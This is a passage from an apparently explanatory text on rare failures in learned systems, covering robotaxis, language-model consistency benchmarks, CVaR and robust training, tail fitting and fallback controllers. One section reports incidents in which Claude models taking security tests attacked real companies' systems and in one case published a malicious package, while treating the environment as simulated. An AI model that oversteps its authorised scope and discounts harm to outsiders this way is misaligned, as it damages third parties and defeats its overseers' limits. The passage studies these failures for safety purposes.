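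The disagreement is about whether the confirmations were preventing crashes. If assistants nearly always agreed with the car, Waymo can safely let cars cross dark intersections without asking, and the next power cut will cause fewer jams. But if assistants sometimes stopped a car from pulling out in front of a bus, the change will reduce jams at the expense of more crashes. Waymo could settle much of the disagreement by publishing how often its assistants overruled the car.

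### When a one-in-ten-million mistake happens every day

Language models have the same problem on a larger scale. If people make a billion requests a day and the model makes a serious mistake in one out of ten million, it makes 100 serious mistakes a day. A developer who tested a million requests before release would have a 90% chance of seeing none, so researchers try to forecast rare outputs from near misses.

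An agent is a language model that acts as well as answers, for example by running programs or sending messages. Its tasks can take thousands of steps. If each step has a 0.1% chance of an error that the agent never corrects, the agent completes a 1,000-step task without such an error only 37% of the time. This calculation shows why a small error rate matters more in longer tasks, but it isn't a prediction for any real agent, because agents often notice and correct their errors.

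Copies of a model also share parameters, as robotaxis share software, so a prompt that misleads one copy will often mislead many others. A million people may send similar prompts on the same day.

### Being right every time

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured how consistently 18 language models answer easy questions, whereas the usual method is to ask each question once and count the correct answers. The test has 544 questions in groups of four, each group built around one original question. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them.

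The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. Given four tries, they succeeded in every group of closely related versions of a question. But they averaged 86% when they had to be right consistently, across both repeated tries and the versions in a group. For the 18 models, the success rate within four tries was 8 to 80 percentage points higher than the rate of consistent success. Since the best models could solve every group, their remaining errors come mostly from using an ability unreliably.

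Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. More reasoning time helped much less with these errors than with text, perhaps because reasoning can't recover a detail the model misread in the picture.

Each original question in the test had to make at least one of five models fail in at least one of four tries, and the failure had to look absurd to a person. Kelly and colleagues in effect searched for failures and then measured reliability on what they found, so the test doesn't measure how often models fail in ordinary use. The questions are also single exchanges, with no tools or long tasks.

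*EarthRecord* (2026) tested agents that use four decades of satellite images to answer questions about how land has changed. Each agent attempted each of 226 questions three times. The percentages below are calculated from the published counts of how often each agent was right.

| Model | Average of single runs | Right at least once | Right all three times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 89% | 91% | 85% |
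| GPT-6 Sol | 89% | 93% | 84% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 81% | 85% | 77% |
| DeepSeek Flash | 81% | 90% | 68% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 62% | 78% | 41% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 40% | 63% | 19% |

GPT-6 Astra and DeepSeek Flash have the same average score, but Astra answers 77% of the questions correctly all three times, compared with 68% for DeepSeek Flash. DeepSeek Flash answers more of the questions correctly at least once. A user who can check the answers and try again might prefer DeepSeek Flash, while a company that runs the agent unattended would probably prefer Astra.

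The best agents mostly fail on the same questions each time. Opus 5.5 answered 85% of the questions correctly in all three runs. If its errors had been independent between runs, that figure would have been about 70%. Taking the majority answer from three runs would therefore raise its score by only about one point. Three runs are also too few to detect a failure that happens once in 1,000, so neither study measures the rarest and worst failures.

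### Models that were told they were in a simulation

In September 2026, the AI company Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into other organisations' computer systems. The models were taking security tests in which they had to retrieve hidden information from a fictional target. They were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected, and they attacked real systems while trying to complete the exercise.

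Such incidents are extremely rare across all of Anthropic's testing, at about one run in 69 million. The company first reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which an agent had broken into real systems, according to its July report (quoted in Willison, 2026). It later found a seventh, then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe. But nearly all of those runs lacked the unusual combination of a hacking task, a promise of isolation and a working internet connection.

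When Anthropic recreated that combination, Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time. The 80% figure is an uncertain guide to real behaviour, since the recreated test really was a simulation. The failure resembles that of DeepMind's maze agents, which failed rarely overall but almost always in a few mazes. In four separate runs of one exercise, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the same real company.

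Anthropic had never tested its models in a security exercise that gave mixed signs of being simulated or real and had no permitted solution. Proper isolation of the test environments would have prevented the incidents, and the company at first described the incidents as closer to operational failures. It later concluded that the models had also behaved badly, because they interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing and pursued the task even when doing so could cause harm.

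### Missed evidence or a faulty aim?

All of these models were under-sensitive in the sense defined earlier, because they kept attacking when the change from a simulated to a real setting meant they should have stopped. Some failed to recognise the change and others recognised it and carried on, but the definition covers both because it concerns only behaviour.

Anthropic's internal research model spent a long time checking whether the internet it could reach was real, and wrongly concluded that it was a complete copy of the real one. When it later realised its mistake, it stopped its attack at once. This looks like a failure to recognise the setting, but when Anthropic reran the model from points in the same transcript, it usually continued the attack, so it may have stopped the first time by luck.

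Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. It went ahead much less often when it was given more clues that nobody had authorised the attack. It failed mainly because it wrongly believed the attack was allowed and did not check.

In the most worrying case, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed, while its written reasoning repeatedly described its environment as simulated. Separate copies of the model, shown the same evidence piece by piece without the earlier context, were much more likely to recognise that the environment was real, so the model was able to interpret the evidence. When Anthropic edited the transcript to make it more obvious that the environment was real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but hardly changed its behaviour. It stopped only when the evidence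 was unambiguous.

This is fairly strong evidence that the fault was in Mythos 5's goals and how little weight it gave to harm. An agent that gave enough weight to harming outsiders would stop well before it was certain that its target was real, because stopping loses only a test score if the world is simulated, while continuing damages somebody's systems if it is real. Suppose completing the exercise is worth 1 and attacking a real company is worth −1,000. Continuing is then worthwhile only if the probability that the company is real is below about one in 1,000. A model that continues until the evidence is unambiguous is acting as if the harm hardly mattered.

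Training could produce such a model without rewarding harm to outsiders. An isolated exercise has no outsiders, so "complete the task" and "complete the task without harming anyone outside it" lead to the same actions and reward, just as "run right" and "collect the coin" did in CoinRun. This explanation is plausible but unproven. Anthropic found no single root cause. If the training tasks had directly rewarded the biased reasoning, one might expect it to have become more common during training, but it didn't. Adding more training environments aimed at alignment reduced it.

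Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate incident in which the UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for a security test, and the model still took unauthorised actions on the live internet. This also suggests that the false promise of isolation wasn't the whole problem.

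## Training against rare failures and falling back when they occur

Developers can train a policy against rare failures by changing the objective so that bad outcomes count for more, or by training it on difficult cases. They can also add a second system that takes over in situations the policy can't handle.

### Preparing for the worst dynamics

A robust Markov decision process replaces the single rule for how the environment changes with a set of rules 𝒫, called the uncertainty set. *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (*Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025)) gives the usual objective, which is to find the policy with the highest expected return under the worst rule in the set:

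max_π min_{P ∈ 𝒫} J_P(π).

Domain randomisation averages over its variations instead, so a rare but disastrous one may hardly affect the result.

A program can solve an ordinary decision process with the Bellman equation, which defines the value V(s) of a state in terms of the values of the states that can follow it. The robust version adds a minimum:

V(s) = max_a min_{P ∈ 𝒫(s,a)} Σ_s′ P(s′) [r(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)].

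Here 𝒫(s, a) contains every distribution over next states that the engineers consider possible after action a in state s. The program starts with a guess for each V(s), computes the right-hand side, and repeats with the results as its new guesses. *Policy Gradient for Rectangular Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2023) explains that each round multiplies the largest error by at most γ. With γ at 0.9, 44 rounds reduce the largest error to less than 1% of its original size.

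This equation assumes rectangularity, meaning that the worst case for one state and action doesn't limit the worst case for any other. Without some such structure, the problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every large case in a reasonable time. *An Efficient Solution to s-Rectangular Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2023) notes that the problem is NP-hard even for convex sets, which usually make optimisation easier. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) shows that rectangular sets are the only ones for which a Bellman equation works for all rewards, starting states and discount factors.

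Rectangularity can make a policy far too cautious. Suppose a trip crosses ten stretches of road, and a car slides off a dry stretch 1% of the time and an icy one 5% of the time. The return is 1 for arriving, −3 for sliding off, and 0 for staying parked. The engineers know that at most one stretch is icy. In the worst case, the car slides off on 13% of trips, so driving has an expected return of about 0.5.

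A rectangular set with these ten stretches as its states can't represent "at most one", because that rule links the stretches. The set has to allow ice on all ten, which raises the chance of sliding off to 40% and lowers the expected return to about −0.6. The robust policy therefore stays parked, even though driving is worthwhile in every situation the engineers consider possible.

Weaker assumptions reduce this problem. *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (2026) describes two, including one under which the worst case for each state is set before the agent picks an action. Engineers can also shrink the set of dynamics considered, but the guarantee no longer holds if the real dynamics fall outside it.

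### CVaR as protection against a limited opponent

Maximising CVaR, the average return over a fixed worst share of episodes, is a milder form of the same idea. In *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*, Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015) imagine an opponent who can multiply the probability of each change in the environment, as long as the product of the multipliers along any episode doesn't exceed 1/ρ. They prove that a policy's expected return against the worst such opponent equals its CVaR over the worst share ρ of episodes.

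For the worst 5% of episodes, the budget is 20. Taxi policy A crashes on one trip in 100,000, and the opponent would use the whole budget to make crashes 20 times as likely, or one trip in 5,000. The expected return would then be 1 − 10,000/5,000 = −1, which is the CVaR calculated earlier.

The budget prevents the worst from happening at every step. An opponent who makes one slide four times as likely can make a later one at most five times as likely. This is why Chow and colleagues consider their set much less conservative than a rectangular one. But multiplying a probability of zero by twenty leaves it at zero, so maximising CVaR doesn't protect against a tram crossing that the simulator doesn't contain.

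Chow and colleagues also proposed a Bellman equation for CVaR that adds the current risk level to the state. *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (2023) gives a counterexample in which this method returns a suboptimal policy, no matter how finely it divides the risk levels. Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, trace the fault to the value the method calculates, which can be higher than the policy's actual CVaR and so make the policy look safer than it is.

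They also construct a problem in which no single policy of this kind is best at every starting risk level, and they recommend training a separate policy for each level. These findings undermine the algorithm, but the link between CVaR and reweighting still holds because it follows from a standard way of writing CVaR.

### Learning from the worst episodes

Most researchers who train neural networks on CVaR use policy gradients instead. The program runs N episodes, finds the return q at the edge of the worst share ρ, and estimates the gradient as

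1/(ρN) × Σ (Rᵢ − q) × ∇ log π(episode i),

where the sum covers only episodes whose return Rᵢ is at most q, and ∇ log π is the direction that makes the episode's actions more likely. Because Rᵢ − q is never positive, each update makes the actions in the worst episodes less likely. *Algorithms for CVaR Optimization in MDPs* (2014) proves that its gradient algorithms converge, but only to a policy that beats similar policies. A very different one might be better.

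*Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (Greenberg et al., 2022) analyses two problems with this method. The first is that it wastes data. With 400 episodes per update and a share of 5%, the program learns from 20 and discards the other 380.

The second drawback is that training can leave out the program's successes. Greenberg and colleagues show this in a maze with a short path and a long path to a target worth 16 points. On 20% of episodes, a guard on the short path demands a payment averaging 32 points. The agent also loses a point per step, up to 32. The short path has the best average return, but the long path has the best CVaR over the worst 5% of episodes.

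With standard CVaR training, the agent never learned the long path, even though it took that path in up to half the episodes in a batch. Those episodes went well, so none was among the worst 5%. At most training steps, in each of the worst 20 episodes, the agent wandered until it had lost 32 points. These episodes had identical returns, so Rᵢ − q was zero for each and the policy didn't change.

If the worst 25% of returns are all the same, the chance of escaping within a million updates of 400 episodes each is below one in ten million, and bigger batches reduce it further. Starting from a policy trained to maximize average return doesn't help either, because that policy already tends to take the short path.

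Greenberg and colleagues' remedy has two parts. Training begins with all episodes and gradually narrows to the worst 5%, so early training includes successes. A sampler also learns which conditions lead to low returns and produces them more often, which in this case means more frequent guards and larger penalties for meeting them. The agent learned the long path when trained with both parts. With only the gradual narrowing, it learned the short path, and with only the sampler, it still failed to learn from its successes.

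The researchers also tested the method on a simulated car that follows an erratic driver for 30 seconds. The driver brakes hard in about 4% of episodes. The new method lowered the cost of the worst 1% of episodes by 28% compared with the other methods, mostly by keeping a greater distance from the driver. Standard CVaR training did worse on this measure than training on the average.

In a third task, an agent had to rent enough computers to handle occasional surges in demand. An agent trained with standard CVaR rented eight at all times, while one trained with the new method normally rented five and responded to surges as they came. This suggests that some of the excessive caution in CVaR policies comes from poor learning rather than from the objective. However, the sampler works only if the engineers can control the dangerous conditions, so they must already know roughly what those conditions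 are.

### Learning the distribution of returns

Distributional reinforcement learning trains a network to predict the range of returns that may follow an action, instead of only their average. A common version predicts quantiles. To teach the network the 5% quantile, training penalizes it 0.95 for each point its prediction is too high and 0.05 for each point it is too low. The average penalty is smallest when 5% of returns fall below the prediction. The agent can then choose the action with the highest average over its lowest quantiles.

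This method uses every episode, but its estimates are poor where data are sparse. Somavaji NS, Wang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Extreme Risk Mitigation in Reinforcement Learning using Extreme Value Theory* that, for a given quantile level, the variance of the estimate is inversely proportional to the square of the density of returns at that quantile. If returns near the quantile are ten times as sparse, the typical error is ten times as large. Greenberg and colleagues found that distributional methods can also ignore successes when they optimise CVaR.

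### Fitting the tail from a few bad episodes

Extreme-value methods try to get more out of the bad episodes that did occur. The program picks a high threshold u and looks at how far each loss exceeds it. For many distributions, the excess x approximately follows a generalised Pareto distribution if u is high enough:

P(excess ≤ x) = 1 − (1 + ξx/σ)^(−1/ξ).

The scale σ measures the typical size of the excess, and the shape ξ measures how heavy the tail is. When ξ is zero, the formula becomes 1 − e^(−x/σ). Once the program has estimated both numbers, it can extend the curve to losses larger than any in its data.

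The result depends heavily on ξ. Suppose 40 out of 1,000 episodes have a loss above 50, and σ is 10.

| Shape ξ | Loss exceeded once in 100,000 episodes |
|---|---|
| 0 | 133 |
| 0.2 | 263 |
| 0.4 | 715 |

With only 40 bad episodes, the standard error of ξ is about 0.2, so an ordinary sampling error can double the forecast or more.

Somavaji NS and colleagues added a fitted tail to a distributional method and tested it on simulated robots. At each step when a robot moved too fast or leaned too far, it had a 5% chance of receiving a large penalty. The table compares their method with three other risk-averse methods, with results averaged over five agents.

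| Robot | Steps over the limit | Other methods | Total reward | Best of the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 2.9% | 17–41% | 1,502 | 1,522 |
| Hopper | 3.7% | 11–56% | 257 | 374 |
| Walker | 3.0% | 15–20% | 173 | 588 |

The method kept all three robots within their limits much more of the time. It gave up almost no reward on HalfCheetah but most of the achievable reward on Walker. The penalties weren't very rare, though. An agent over the limit for a fifth of its 100,000 training steps would receive about 1,000 of them. The program also fits the tail to the network's own predictions, so the tail can't reflect a kind of accident that never affected those predictions.

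Pérez Mendoza and Godin tested rarer events in finance. Their policy trades a share to offset the possible loss on an option it has sold, which pays out if the share price, initially 100, is above 140 after 63 trading days. Occasional price jumps can make this loss large. The researchers trained one network on ordinary CVaR over the worst 0.1% of outcomes and an identical one on a CVaR estimated from a fitted tail.

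On 100,000 ordinary price paths, the two policies performed almost identically. On 3,000 paths from the most extreme 0.1%, the fitted tail reduced the average loss from 17.5 to 10.0 and the largest loss from 114 to 84. The advantage remained when the training set shrank from 400,000 paths to 50,000, of which only about 50 would be that extreme.

This is encouraging evidence that a fitted tail can help when bad outcomes are scarce. But the extreme test paths came from the same simulator as the training paths. Pérez Mendoza and Godin also caution that overall risk may not fall by as much. Only one path in 1,000 is extreme, so the improvement changes the overall average loss by less than 0.01.

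### Language models: avoiding bad answers or finding rare good ones

Developers often train language models on people's preferences between pairs of answers. In one approach, the model plays against a copy of itself, and its payoff is the probability that people would prefer its answer to the copy's. In *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty*, Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues (2026) replace the average payoff with a measure that gives more weight to bad results. They prove that one model can still play both sides, which saves a lot of computation.

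An answer counted as a win only when a judge preferred it and it was also safer than the opponent's. On the worst 12.5% of randomly chosen prompts, the best version of the model won 37.1% of the time, compared with 27.1% for the same method trained on the average. There was no significant loss in how often people would prefer its answers overall.

The evidence is fairly weak, because 12.5% of 100 prompts is only 12 or 13 prompts, and the margins of error were around ten points. The improvement was smaller, three to seven points, on three other sets of prompts. A failure on one prompt in eight is also much more common than the one-in-ten-million mistakes that matter at scale.

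Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning made programs run faster by favouring rare high rewards, which are at the opposite end of the distribution from rare failures. It weights each reward level by 1/p, where p is the probability of exceeding that level. A level that the model exceeds once in 10,000 attempts gets a weight of 10,000, while one that it exceeds 99% of the time gets a weight of 1.01. The method therefore gives hardly any extra weight to eliminating the last 1% of failures.

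Ramasubramanian and colleagues found that their method wrote correct programs on a single try less often than models trained on the average, which succeeded more than 98% of the time. That is acceptable for a programmer who can test 1,000 attempts and keep the best one, but a car gets only one attempt at each junction.

### Practising on generated hard cases

Developers can also generate difficult situations and train on them. Greenberg and colleagues' sampler does this within a fixed family of conditions. An adversarial curriculum goes further by using a second program to design environments for the agent and change them as the agent improves.

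A designer program that is rewarded whenever the agent does badly will soon produce mazes with no exit. Rewarding it for the agent's regret, the gap between the best possible return and the agent's own, avoids this because regret is zero in an unsolvable maze. The best possible return is usually unknown, so developers may train a second agent and estimate regret as the difference between the two agents' returns. This resembles the check that Kang and colleagues used to discard impossible driving tests, and it has the same weakness. If both agents make the same mistake, the estimated regret is low, and the designer earns little reward for mazes that expose the mistake.

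A regret-based curriculum could help in CoinRun, where agents learned to run right because the coin was always at the right end of the level. If the program that designs the levels can move the coin, its search for high regret would keep producing levels with the coin elsewhere. Otherwise, the agent would still learn to run right.

Overrepresenting hard cases in training can also distort a policy's ordinary behaviour. Suppose a child runs into the road on one real trip in 100,000 but on half of all training trips. The policy with the highest training return might crawl past every parked car. Developers can correct for this with importance-sampling weights, but each trip with a child would then have a weight of 0.00002, so these trips would again have little influence on training. Greenberg and colleagues limit their weights to between 0.2 and 5, which reduces noise but makes the policy somewhat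 more cautious than the true frequencies would justify.

Practice on known failures can leave others untouched, as the Go programs showed when new opponents beat the repaired versions.

### Detecting unfamiliar situations

A fallback needs a signal that the policy may be about to fail. Some detectors measure how far an observation is from the training data, while others compare the outputs of several networks and raise an alarm when they differ too much.

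False alarms are a serious problem when real danger is rare. Suppose one taxi trip in 100,000 includes a situation that the policy can't handle, and a detector catches 99% of those situations but also raises a false alarm on 1% of other trips. In a million trips, it would catch about ten of those situations and raise about 10,000 false alarms. If the car stops at each alarm, and one stop in 1,000 causes a crash, the false alarms would cause about ten crashes, as many as the detector could prevent.

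With a higher alarm threshold, the system raises fewer false alarms but misses more real dangers. Disagreement between two networks like D'Amour and colleagues' image classifiers would be a very poor alarm, because those classifiers often disagreed on ordinary images too.

Some failures produce no alarm. KataGo's estimates, for example, usually showed no sign of trouble until just before it lost a large group of stones. A detector may also flag something unusual but harmless, such as red asphalt, and miss a danger that looks ordinary. Black ice looks much like a wet road, so a detector that relies on camera images might not flag it until the car skids.

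### Backup controllers and shields

A verified backup controller is a simple controller that engineers have proved will keep a car safe if it takes over in any of a known set of states. The learned policy drives while the car is in that set, and the backup takes over before the car can leave it.

For example, the backup might brake in a straight line after a delay of half a second. At 30 m/s, it needs a gap of at least 72 metres to avoid a stationary obstacle on a road with a friction coefficient of 0.8, or 168 metres if the coefficient is 0.3. If the engineers assume 0.3, the backup will often interrupt ordinary driving on dry roads. If they assume 0.8, the proof doesn't apply to snow. Neither proof covers a car that approaches from behind.

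A shield checks each action before the agent carries it out. If the action could lead to a state with no safe continuation, the shield substitutes a permitted one. This interferes less than handing over control, but the shield needs an accurate model of the dynamics and a correct view of the scene. The Cruise car that dragged a pedestrian had misclassified the collision, so a shield using the same information might have let it pull over.

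Policies can also become dependent on shields. If a policy trains with a shield that always brakes in time, it may never learn to brake by itself. Developers can penalize each intervention, but the policy may then learn to stay well away from anything that triggers the shield. Interventions may also become common when the environment changes, as they did in the pole-balancing experiment when the mass was lower than in training.

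Developers can also train the backup policy. *Safer Autonomous Driving in a Stochastic, Partially-Observable Environment by Hierarchical Contingency Planning* describes a simulated car that must cross an intersection without knowing which other drivers will give way. The researchers trained one policy to cross quickly and a backup that was penalised for driving at similar speeds to the first. Half of the backup's training episodes began in states the first policy had reached, so that it could practise taking over.

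In further tests that varied how the other drivers behaved, the fast policy crossed safely only 49.6% of the time, and the backup 95.4%. A backup that had not practiced from the fast policy's states succeeded 88.5% of the time. A planner that switched between the fast policy and this backup raised the rate only to 89.0%, but got a better average score for crossing quickly.

The planner simulates each policy against every type of driver it considers possible and picks the one with the fewest collisions. It has no protection against a driver who fits none of those types, such as one who stops halfway across. The experiment included only cooperative and aggressive drivers, so the results don't show how well the planner would handle such a driver.

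According to the same study, backups that follow a fixed sequence of actions are flawed because other road users react to what the car does. Stopping, the most common example, is usually safe on a quiet street but can cause a crash on a freeway. A car can ask a person for help instead, but remote assistants can be too slow or wrong, as happened in San Francisco and Austin.

### What the methods require and cost

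The table compares five of the measured results. The experiments used very different tasks, so the sizes of the improvements aren't comparable.

| Method | What it requires | Improvement | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling dangerous conditions (Greenberg and colleagues) | Control over those conditions | 28% lower cost in the worst 1% of drives | Greater distance from the car ahead |
| Fitted tail, walking robot (Somavaji NS and colleagues) | Enough bad outcomes to fit a curve | 3% of steps over the limit, against 15–20% | Reward of 173, against up to 588 |
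| Fitted tail, hedging (Pérez Mendoza and Godin) | A realistic model of price jumps | Average loss of 10.0 in extreme markets, against 17.5 | Little visible in ordinary markets |
| Risk-sensitive preferences (Horwitz and colleagues) | A reliable model of preferences | 37% wins on the worst prompts, against 27% | No significant loss in average preference |
| Learned backup at an intersection | Practice in the states where it may take over | 95% safe crossings, against 50% | Slower crossings |

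The rarest events in these experiments were the extreme price paths, at one in 1,000. Taxi policy A's crashes are 100 times as rare, and none of the experiments shows that a method works for events that rare.

Combining training with a fallback can make failures much rarer, but only if the fallback catches the failures that remain after training. If a policy fails on one trip in 100,000 and a fallback catches 99% of those failures, the combined failure rate is one trip in ten million. But suppose the developer measured that 99% on a test set where most failures involved strange-looking objects, and then trained the policy until it could handle nearly all of those. The remaining failures might mostly happen in scenes that look ordinary. If the fallback caught only 20% of them, the combined rate would be one in 125,000, hardly better than the policy alone.
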